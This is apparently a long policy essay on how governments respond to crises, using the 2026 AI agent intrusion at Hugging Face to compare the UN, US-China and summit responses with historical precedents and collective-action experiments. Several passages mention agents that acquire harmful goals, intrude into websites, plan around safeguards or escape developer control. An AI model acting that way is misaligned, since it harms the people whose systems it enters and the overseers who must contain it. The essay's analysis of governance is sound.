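| UN scientific panel's brief, 21 September | An expert assessment of the risks from AI agents | The panel met again in November |
| Security Council meeting, 23 September | Proposals from four speakers | No reported decision |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 25–26 September | A few sentences in each government's account of a summit | The channel was still being set up in mid-November |
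| Shenzhen summit, 18–19 November | Praise for existing discussions of AI | The US Treasury secretary described an unwritten agreement on military AI |
| Barbados summit, 23 November | A call to start talks on a framework for managing risks | The UN's forum on AI is due to meet in May 2027 |

### The United Nations

The UN could respond quickly because it already had a suitable body. The General Assembly had created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate said the panel and a new forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, were a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

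The forum opened in Geneva on 6 July, shortly before the intrusion. One of its chairs, the Estonian diplomat Rein Tammsaar, hoped it would begin "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the conference that wrote the UN Charter. Not all governments shared that ambition. Across more than 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

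The panel devoted its first thematic brief, on 21 September, to AI agents and the Hugging Face intrusion. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. A real system had now met all three conditions, he said in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel also found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, which is less alarming because companies already know how to improve ordinary security. But it doubted that existing safeguards would work against agents that could understand and plan around them.

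The brief discussed incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine as possible models. The panel can only advise, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its work will inform the next session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Two days after the brief, France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers were Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Their proposals, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises, overlapped a good deal:

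- Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and rapid ways to report and classify incidents.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify commitments and notify one another of serious incidents.
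- Clement Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their agents did.

All four called for better information about incidents, so a government could have drawn on them to propose a reporting duty. The Council could have made such a duty binding, but the United States has a veto, and Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

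Many other governments were concerned. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 135 countries, up from about 50 in 2025. The incidents probably contributed to the increase, though AI was also spreading quickly.

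### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The most specific promise came from Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate statements they published. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement used "AI" throughout.

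The brief statements left most practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a few more details in a speech reported on 11 November. He said each country should be able to warn the other promptly, and that he expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reported that the two countries were still establishing the channel.

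Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government seems to have announced since then that the November exchange took place.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that a working channel would also need each government to first require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. Triolo thought a likely threshold was an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

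The choice of threshold matters because the Hugging Face intrusion would clearly meet Triolo's but might not meet Chan's. Neither threshold would guarantee a warning to Australia, which is not part of the arrangement. Countries that use American or Chinese AI systems but do not produce their own would still depend on companies or one of the two governments to tell them what had happened.

### Whether the intrusion led to the dialogue

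The dialogue was under way before July. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue, as reported in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* and South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The White House had not yet formally announced it, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted, but Bessent had confirmed the plan in interviews. On 21 July, Quartz (2026) cited a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in talks in September, before Xi's visit.

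Those talks explain the wording of the September statements. The two countries' economic teams met the weekend before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) appeared on 21 September. Berkowitz adds that Bessent used the meetings to work on the incident channel. So the "next exchange" was probably the one after that weekend's meetings. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also refers to the "next round".

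American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks made little progress.

The intrusion may still have changed what the two governments discussed. In May, Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", mainly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The main worry then was Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it. Shortly before the September summit, Bessent also mentioned agents acting out of control, according to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site. The incident channel was also a more definite commitment than anything announced in May.

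The July intrusion could plausibly explain both changes, but the only evidence is their timing and Bessent's choice of words. The protocol he had in mind in May might already have included some form of warning system. As with the ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, the shock seems more likely to have strengthened an existing plan than to have created one. Unlike the ozone plan, which became a binding treaty, the AI dialogue has not yet produced even a joint text.

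### The Shenzhen summit

The leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Observers expected China, the host, to push for AI regulation. In their final declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook, the leaders instead praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion of AI, including its own AI initiative, according to *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. APEC leaders had first adopted an AI initiative in 2025, before any of these incidents (Regan, 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*). At that meeting, Xi also proposed a global body to govern AI.

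APEC's Shenzhen Outlook warned of data leaks and online scams, both familiar problems of the digital economy. It is voluntary for APEC's members, according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi also met separately. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But VOA reported that no written statement after the meeting included the new agreement.

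Without a text, it is hard to know what the leaders agreed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that in the interview Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to major operations. Using a small drone that selected its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Either government could later choose the version that suited it, and neither has described a way to check that the other is complying.

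The summit also included the first meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin. They issued a joint declaration on nuclear risks and other matters, but Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) does not list AI among the declaration's subjects.

### The Barbados summit

The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held on 23 November, was more clearly linked to the incidents. Gill said in Goldberg's pre-summit interview, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that concern about AI models hacking into websites and acting against human goals had led to the summit. The organisers did not plan to negotiate rules. They expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

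The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments at the meeting to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times reports that he wanted it in place by the following year, with independent oversight. He had already asked for such a framework at the General Assembly in September. Gill said it was meant to help countries build their own safety systems and would not be a treaty or a regulation.

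Such a framework could still be useful. Guterres hoped countries would adopt common terms, test AI systems in comparable ways and share lessons from serious incidents, according to *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) from WAM, the United Arab Emirates' state news agency. Many countries would need help to do any of this. Gill cited a count of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Guterres has proposed a global fund to build this capacity, which would pass the test of a shared fund if governments paid into it.

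Groups of countries have also signed declarations. Before the summit, Gill said 32 states and the European Commission had signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models. In a video message, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that he argued market access should depend on accepting the call's principles.

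Macron's condition resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. A large group of countries with valuable markets could put real pressure on AI companies. But governments could enforce the condition only if it set out duties as precise as the Protocol's.

The panel of scientists held its second meeting alongside the summit, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to pursue the framework.

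### The White House accord and the refusal to slow down

The United States preferred voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026), but nobody can enforce it in court. It gives other governments no right to see what the auditors find. The accord may improve safety inside the companies, but it does not build an international institution.

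The Brussels Times reported that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Bengio told the Security Council that the companies could slow down if they chose to. In Congress, Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in the most advanced AI work.

Trump has rejected that course. At the General Assembly he promised to "encourage" AI, "not rein it in", though he also said the United States would watch it closely. In Shenzhen he again vowed to oppose "globalist" regulation, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Yet the same day, Fox News reported him as saying that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules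 and objected only to international ones, but he has not explained the difference.

Chinese officials have been more favourable to international rules, but they have not endorsed a slowdown either. In May the foreign ministry called on the two countries to promote the "development and governance" of AI. In Shenzhen, Xi asked other leaders to keep technology development open. That request was partly aimed at American limits on the sale of advanced chips, which have long annoyed Beijing.

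On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened those limits by restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced AI chips in data centres outside China. It also increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries. The change followed a scandal over alleged chip smuggling and Chinese espionage involving Nvidia's former chief executive, so there is little reason to attribute it to the July intrusion.

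Governments created no new international institution in the first months after the intrusion, judged by the tests used for earlier crises. The US-China channel came closest, and could qualify if the two governments give it staff and agree on what they must report. Governments did not respond to the intrusion with widespread retrenchment either. The United States imposed binding export restrictions in June and November, but the June restrictions came before the intrusion and the November ones had other causes. The two-year outcome cannot be judged until summer 2028.

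The chip restrictions could still affect the dialogue, since China wanted to discuss export controls in Geneva in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should refuse to trade chips for Chinese safety commitments. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that discussing chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks. After Shenzhen, Bessent similarly said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries.

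## Conditions that separate the cases

The AI talks of 2026 are too recent to judge, so evidence about what leads governments to build institutions has to come from older crises. Seven conditions each seemed to matter in at least one of those crises. The table compares seven cases on these conditions as they stood when governments had to decide. The COVID-19 emergency appears twice because EU members withheld masks from one another in March 2020 but agreed to borrow together that July.

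| | Depression, 1931–33 | Bretton Woods and the UN, 1944–45 | Atomic control, 1946 | Ozone, 1985–87 | Bank panic, 2008 | COVID-19 supplies, 2020–21 | EU recovery fund, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival good | Yes (gold) | Yes (credit) | Yes (military advantage) | No | Yes, until the Federal Reserve created more dollars | Yes | Yes (money) |
| Cooperating alone pays | No | No | No | Yes, for the United States | Yes, for the United States | No | No |
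| Capable organisation | Weak | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Willing leader | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in finance | No | Yes |
| Ready remedy | No | Yes | On paper | In part | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agreed cause | No | Mostly | Yes | In part | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Good relations among the major powers | No | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, within the EU |
| **Result** | Retrenchment | Institutions | No agreement | Institutions | Both | Retrenchment | Institutions |

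A country has reason to cooperate alone if it would gain from doing its part even when no other country did. A willing leader is a country prepared to bear more than its share of the burden.

A capable organisation is not enough to make states cooperate. In 2020 the WHO had thousands of staff, almost every country as a member and binding regulations, yet governments closed their borders against its advice and competed for vaccines. An organisation is not strictly necessary either, since the governments that met at Bretton Woods had none that could manage exchange rates. But they needed more than two years of preparation, whereas central banks in 2008 could enlarge their swap lines within days. An existing organisation may affect how quickly states cooperate more than whether they do.

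An international institution can work without universal membership, as long as it includes the countries that could undo the benefit for everyone else. The Soviet Union never joined the IMF or the World Bank, and only 23 countries signed the first GATT agreement. The absence of other countries mattered little because outsiders could not stop members from lending to one another or cutting tariffs. International atomic control, by contrast, would have failed if even one country had built bombs outside the system.

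Whether a good is rival predicts the outcome less well than the contrast between ozone and masks suggests. Governments needed a rival good in six of the seven cases, and in three of those six they still built or enlarged institutions. In each of the three, one country had plenty to share or could get more. After the war the United States had money to lend, in 2008 the Federal Reserve could create dollars, and in 2020 Germany could borrow cheaply. By contrast, nobody could produce enough masks in March 2020 or enough vaccine in early 2021.

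Only in the ozone and 2008 cases could a state gain by cooperating even if others did not, and both cases led to institutions. This is encouraging, but it rests on two cases, and the United States made few costly cuts in CFCs until it had a treaty. Every success had a willing leader. So did one of the three failures, atomic control, but there the leader's offer required its main rival to take the first risk.

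Good relations among the major powers is the only condition that matches every result, but judgements of it are also the most easily biased by hindsight. The United States, Britain and France had fought on the same side in the First World War, and in 1933 they were quarrelling over currencies and debts but were not enemies. If the London conference had succeeded, historians might well describe their relations at the time as fairly good.

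### As many conditions as cases

The table's main weakness is that it has as many conditions as cases. Seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways, and the seven cases cover at most seven of them, so many different explanations will fit.

A condition could match all seven results by luck. If every entry in the table were a coin toss and 2008 counted as a success, a given condition would do so with a probability of 1 in 128, and at least one of the seven conditions would do so about 5 percent of the time. An analyst who also tried pairs of conditions, such as "a leader and a remedy" or "a leader or a remedy", could find a perfect match by luck about 12 percent of the time. The real risk is higher because whoever fills in the table already knows how each case ended.

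The cases are also not independent of each other. The designers of Bretton Woods were trying to prevent another 1931, central bankers in 2008 had studied the Depression, and the bans on mask exports and the EU recovery fund came out of the same pandemic. One clear counterexample in the table can rule out a claim, such as the idea that having an organisation is sufficient for cooperation, but the table can't show which conditions matter most.

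An eighth case shows how easily the pattern can change. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the Soviet government admitted it only after a Swedish plant had detected the radiation. Within five months, despite the Cold War, governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other countries of an accident and one on helping after an accident. Wilkinson and colleagues partly credit the International Atomic Energy Agency, which provided a place to negotiate, and the Soviet Union was already a member. But the agency also existed during the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the Fukushima disaster in 2011. The American accident led to no treaty and the Japanese one to a non-binding action plan. The agency evidently let governments act quickly in 1986, but the fallout across Europe was probably the stronger reason they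 wanted to. The two conventions also required much less of their members than giving up vaccines or bombs would have.

### Two published lists

Two recent works on AI policy list factors drawn from similar crises. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London research institute Chatham House, identified four from the 2008 crisis, COVID-19 and the WannaCry cyberattack. The essay on warning shots lists five, based on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19.

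| Condition in the first table | Wilkinson and colleagues | Essay on warning shots |
|---|---|---|
| Rival good | – | – |
| Cooperating alone pays | Aligned incentives | Political alignment |
| Capable organisation | Established pathways for coordination | Institutional capacity |
| Willing leader | Legitimate authority (in part) | – |
| Ready remedy | – | Available solutions |
| Agreed cause | Framing (in part) | Clear attribution |
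| Good relations among the major powers | Aligned incentives | Political alignment |
| – | – | Harm across borders |

The lists overlap most on organisations and incentives. Neither includes rivalry as a separate condition, although the shortage of masks and vaccines drove much of the conflict in 2020 and 2021.

Wilkinson and colleagues use "framing" to mean whether people see an event as an isolated failure or as a shared threat that justifies unusual measures, and "legitimate authority" to mean that someone can make quick decisions that others accept. They mention that British policymakers framed COVID-19 as a security threat, which let them use resources they could not otherwise have used. However, a government that sees masks as a matter of national security can also more easily justify keeping them at home. Germany's emergency powers let it ban exports at once, just as the Federal Reserve's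 powers let it lend dollars at once. Framing and authority may therefore better explain how forcefully governments respond than whether they respond together.

Wilkinson and colleagues also conclude that crises hitting all the major powers alike are the most likely to produce comprehensive rules. The 2008 crisis fits this conclusion, but COVID-19, which also struck every major economy within a few months, is harder to explain. Shared harm may lead states to want the same solution, but it may also make them compete for the same supplies, such as masks. It probably helps most when the remedy is not scarce.

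WannaCry, which is not in the tables above, was a much smaller event. In May 2017 this malicious software, which encrypted files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. A researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a domain name. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but the attack led to very little international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. The quick fix is another plausible explanation, because it left governments with little they urgently had to solve together.

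The essay overstates how well its claims about attribution and solutions fit the ozone case. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the hole, and Dugoua's patent data suggest that most of the work on substitutes came after the signing, although the essay describes them as ready. Attribution also explains the mask shortage poorly. The dispute over the coronavirus's origin damaged relations between the United States and China, but it had nothing to do with Germany's refusal to sell masks to Italy.

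Harm across borders helps explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not. It does not separate the seven main cases, though, because all of them involved dangers that crossed borders. Such harm may be necessary for any international response, including a hostile one. The essay describes its conditions as overlapping and offers them only as a rough guide.

### What 75 organisations did in 2020

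Studies with larger samples avoid the shortage of cases, but they measure other things. Debre and Dijkstra (2021), in *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations*, searched the websites of 75 major organisations for their responses to the pandemic between March and June 2020 and scored those responses from 0 to 5.

| Score | Response | Organisations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
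| 0–1 | None, or statements only | 22 | The International Whaling Commission did nothing |
| 2–3 | Existing tasks and tools | 35 | The World Trade Organization updated its trade statistics |
| 4–5 | New tasks or new tools | 18 | The IMF created short-term credit lines |

They then used an ordered logit model, which estimates how a characteristic changes the odds of a higher score. Staff numbers mattered most consistently among the features they tested. An organisation with ten times the staff had about 1.6 times the odds of responding more strongly. (They call this a probability, but the model estimates odds.) An organisation with a 50 percent chance of reaching a given score would have about a 62 percent chance with ten times the staff. Organisations with many staff can move people to new work and write proposals while ministers are busy elsewhere. Organisations with broad purposes, such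 as the EU, had roughly eight times the odds of a stronger response than those with narrow purposes. Budgets and the political experience of an organisation's head made no clear difference, although the budget data were poor.

Debre and Dijkstra also compared organisations that included both the United States and China with the rest. They expected rivalry to hold these organisations back but found no significant effect, which seems to contradict the importance of good relations in the seven cases. But the result is very imprecise. A 95 percent range calculated from one of their estimates puts the odds for these organisations anywhere from about a quarter to more than five times the odds for the others. They describe joint membership as a crude measure of rivalry and note that the two governments had few chances to block anything because governing bodies were hardly meeting. The UN Security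 Council, where both have a veto, did not recognise the pandemic as a threat to peace and security until 1 July.

The study measures what organisations did, which can differ greatly from what governments did. The WHO was among the 18 that expanded, because it began managing medical supply chains, but in the same months its members ignored its travel advice. States can evidently retrench while an organisation's work grows. The study also ends too early to show which of the new activities lasted.

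### How crises kill organisations

Crises destroy international institutions as well as create them, although lists of famous crises give the impression that they only create them. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021), in *What kills international organisations?*, traced 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2006, each with a written charter, at least three member states and its own staff or secretariat. Of these, 216 had ceased to exist. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cite another widely used dataset with a similar proportion, 200 out of 534. Some of the defunct organisations merged with others or handed over their work, so the counts overstate how much cooperation ended.

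Death rates were highest in periods of upheaval. The table gives the percentage of existing organisations that ended in selected periods.

| Period | All, per decade | Non-technical | Technical | Less than ten years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–23 | 35% | 46% | 11% | 35% |
| 1929–38 | 22% | 24% | 29% | 26% |
| 1939–49 | 27% | 38% | 16% | 55% |
| 1968–78 | 8% | 12% | 6% | 15% |
| 1989–98 | 18% | 18% | 9% | 10% |

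Technical organisations, which set standards or share scientific data, usually survived wars better than those concerned with security or trade. The International Telecommunication Union has worked continuously since 1865. Countries still need compatible telegraph lines when they distrust each other, and replacing a common standard is expensive. The Depression was an exception, perhaps because governments stopped paying. Organisations with few members were also at greater risk. Those that died in 1968–78 had 8 members on average, compared with 28 for the survivors. Strong central powers and a broad mandate gave no clear protection in either of the two periods that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared in detail, 1939–49 and 1968–78.

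She concludes that young organisations are especially vulnerable in turbulent times. This is clear for 1939–49, when more than half of those under ten years old disappeared. The pattern is weak or absent in her other periods of upheaval. Young organisations disappeared at the same rate as all organisations in 1914–23, and at a lower rate after the Cold War. Her analysis of the whole dataset does indicate that young organisations are generally at greater risk, and that the risk levels off after about 50 years. An institution founded after one crisis may therefore be in some danger if another comes soon, but it is less certain that the crisis itself adds to the danger.

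The fates of two river commissions illustrate the importance of relations among the major powers. The European Commission for the Danube could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding rules, which had helped it survive a near-bankruptcy in 1866. Nazi Germany withdrew from the agreements on both the Danube and the Rhine in 1936, and declared the Danube commission dissolved in 1940. After the war, the Soviet Union controlled most of the Danube countries' votes and rejected Western proposals to revive free navigation under a revised commission. The Rhine commission did much the same job on a river that the Western allies controlled, and it still exists. Because the two commissions were so alike in other ways, they are better evidence for the importance of these relations than the seven cases are.

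### Populism

None of the seven conditions covers domestic politics, which could make a government refuse to cooperate even when everything else favours it. Pevehouse, in *The COVID-19 Pandemic, International Cooperation, and Populism*, considers populism, the belief that politics is a struggle between a pure people and a corrupt elite. He suggests three ways in which it could hinder cooperation:

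- Populists distrust information from international organisations, which they regard as part of the elite. A warning or a reprimand from the WHO would then have less effect on them, and a leader might even boast about the reprimand.
- They object to handing decisions to foreign officials whom the people did not elect.
- They suspect that elites at home will collect the gains from an agreement. Nationalist populists also worry that foreigners will gain more than their own country does.

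The essay does not test these hypotheses with data of its own. It cites a newspaper's observation from June 2020 that the four countries with the most infections (the United States, Britain, Brazil and Russia) all had populist leaders. That is better evidence of how those governments handled the disease at home than of whether they cooperated. Populism also does not explain the first export bans well, because Angela Merkel's Germany and Emmanuel Macron's France were among the countries that withheld masks, and neither leader was a populist.

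The American departure from the WHO is a better match, since officials presented it as an escape from the organisation's constraints. But some evidence goes against the point about handing over decisions. Pevehouse reports a survey experiment by Madsen and colleagues in five European countries, where people objected to a European court's ruling mainly because they disliked the result, and much less because it overruled a national court. He also accepts that the causation may run the other way. Decades of European integration may have helped create the populist movements that now oppose it, so an institution built after one crisis might weaken support for cooperation in the next.

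Populism might belong in the table as an eighth condition, but adding it would make the shortage of cases worse. Pevehouse's argument still helps explain why a common threat may fail to unite people. In many countries in 2020, a brief period of agreement gave way to partisan disputes over the pandemic response.

### Uncertainty about where the danger begins

Besides being unsure of a disaster's cause, governments may not know how bad it would be or how close it is. Experiments in which groups play for money have tested these last two kinds of uncertainty separately and found that they have different effects.

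In the basic experiment, each player can spend some of their money to prevent a disaster. If the group spends less than a threshold amount, everyone takes a large loss. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used the game to model climate talks in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). When players knew the threshold, the fear of missing it turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and groups nearly always avoided the disaster. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold.

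A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ten countries can each spend up to $10 on prevention, and each loses $20 if they together spend less than $50. If the other nine have spent $45, the tenth should add $5, because this saves it $20. If the others have spent nothing, its $10 can't bring the total to $50, so it should keep its money. Both full cooperation and no cooperation are stable, as in the assurance game between two exporters.

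Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere in a range that is *w* dollars wide, with every point equally likely. Once spending has reached the bottom of the range, each extra dollar reduces the chance of disaster by 1/*w*. A country that would lose $20 therefore gains 20/*w* on average from a dollar it spends, and the dollar is worth spending only if

20/*w* > 1, or *w* < 20

| Threshold | Width of range | Gain to the country that spends $1 | Gain to all ten countries |
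|---|---|---|---|
| Between $45 and $55 | $10 | $2.00 | $20 |
| Between $30 and $70 | $40 | $0.50 | $5 |

With the narrow range, each country has reason to keep spending until the group is safe, provided the others do so too. With the wide range, a country gets back only 50 cents for each dollar it spends, although the group gains $5, so every country prefers to leave the spending to others and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The change happens when the range is $20 wide. Uncertainty about the loss doesn't cause this change. If the loss could be anything from $10 to $30, the average is still $20, and a country that bases its decision on the average makes the same choice as before.

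*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) found experimentally that real players behave differently on either side of such a dividing line, and that small changes in uncertainty near the line had large effects on cooperation. In experiments of this type, players who knew the threshold contributed roughly what they had proposed and pledged, while those facing an uncertain threshold pledged less than they had proposed and contributed even less.

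According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups facing even an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups whose losses grew gradually without one. The paper proposes early warning signals as a possible remedy for the uncertainty, because as the danger approached they would narrow the range where the threshold could lie. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, extends this research to thresholds that move.

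These results suggest that experts may do more to help governments cooperate by showing where a danger begins than by showing that it is worse than people thought. But the results do not apply equally to all the cases. The United States did not need to know whether the ozone layer had a threshold, because it gained from each cut in CFCs either way. A government deciding how many masks to export in March 2020 did not know how many its hospitals would need, so keeping them all looked safer. Laboratory players also have no voters, lobbyists or past disputes, and they all face the same loss. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, cooperation over a known threshold is especially likely when players can talk and see what others do. Governments can talk, but they often can't see what others are doing without monitoring.

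### Whether the two patterns are stages

Governments may both retrench and build institutions in the same crisis, usually protecting themselves in the first weeks and building institutions over the following years. The verdicts at three dates offer some support for this.

| Start of the crisis | First weeks | After two years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank failures, 1931 | Retrenchment | More retrenchment | War, and early plans for new institutions |
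| Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | No agreement | Negotiations well advanced | A strong treaty |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Both | Mostly institution-building | Reforms in place, more protectionism |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Retrenchment | Shared EU debt, and a decision to negotiate a global treaty | Not known until 2030 |

The EU in 2020 is the clearest example. Debre and Dijkstra write that the European Commission was slow to act and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered Italy a "heartfelt apology". But by the end of June, the EU had the highest possible score for new tasks and new tools. The Depression fits only loosely, because a world war came between the retrenchment of 1931 and the institutions of the 1940s.

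Other cases don't follow the sequence. Governments did not retrench after the ozone hole was reported, and they had no shortage to protect themselves from. In 2008 the Federal Reserve was lending dollars abroad before Ireland guaranteed its banks. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties in the time most governments took to start lifting their export bans in 2020.

Retrenchment may also come before institution-building simply because it is quicker. A minister can ban exports in an afternoon under existing powers, while a treaty must be drafted, negotiated and ratified. Retrenchment would then come first in almost every crisis even if it had no influence on what followed. If the two are stages of one process, retrenchment should help bring about the later institution.

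There is some evidence that retrenchment can lead to later cooperation, since the EU's joint vaccine purchases and the Pandemic Agreement's rules on sharing vaccines both responded to earlier competition. But retrenchment also leaves distrust behind, which is probably one reason developing countries insist on binding contracts with vaccine companies.

The hypothesis of stages can also obscure the possible harm of delay. Debre and Dijkstra argue instead that the first months of a crisis set the path for later changes, and they treat the opportunity as over by the end of June 2020. That was too early for global health, since WHO members decided 18 months later to negotiate a treaty and amended their regulations in 2024. Yet the EU agreed on shared debt within months, while the global agreement of 2025 is much weaker. Waiting seems to have made WHO members less willing to accept firm duties,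 although the EU also already had far stronger institutions. The ozone treaty, by contrast, became stricter for years after the first shock.

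## Which pattern an AI crisis would more likely follow

The phrase "AI crisis" covers events that have little in common. In the older cases, much depended on what was scarce and who could gain by acting alone, and both differ from one kind of AI crisis to another. For example, governments would need vaccines after an attack with an engineered virus, but would want an AI breakthrough of their own after a rival achieved one.

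| Crisis | What becomes scarce | Who gains by acting alone | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted biological attack | Vaccines, tests and masks | Countries with factories, by keeping supplies at home | COVID-19 |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Defensive AI, computing capacity and engineers | Countries with the best AI companies, by protecting their own networks first | The vaccine race of 2021 |
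| Harm by agents outside their developer's control | Information, and the ability to stop the agents | The developer's home country, by containing them or by hiding the accident | Chernobyl |
| Failure of shared systems | Backup capacity | The provider's home country, by restoring service | The bank panic of 2008 |
| A rival's sudden lead | The lead itself | Any country that thinks it can catch up | Sputnik |

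### An AI-assisted attack

If a small group used AI to design a dangerous virus and released it, one of the scenarios Wilkinson and colleagues describe, hospitals would run short of the same things as in 2020. The agreement meant to reserve a fifth of vaccine production for the WHO is not yet in force. An attack might also make sharing harder than a natural outbreak does. Police would treat the first samples as evidence, so scientists might have to wait for a genetic sequence like the one researchers in Shanghai published in January 2020. Governments might also suspect one another until investigators found the attackers.

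Governments could agree on prevention more easily. A country that stops its companies' models from helping to make biological weapons protects its own people whatever other countries do, much as the United States gained from cutting CFCs. It also gives up nothing that it openly seeks. But one capable model without safeguards, free for anyone to download, could undo much of this work, so the country with the weakest rules would matter most. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans the weapons but has no inspections, and a ban on AI assistance could easily have the same weakness.

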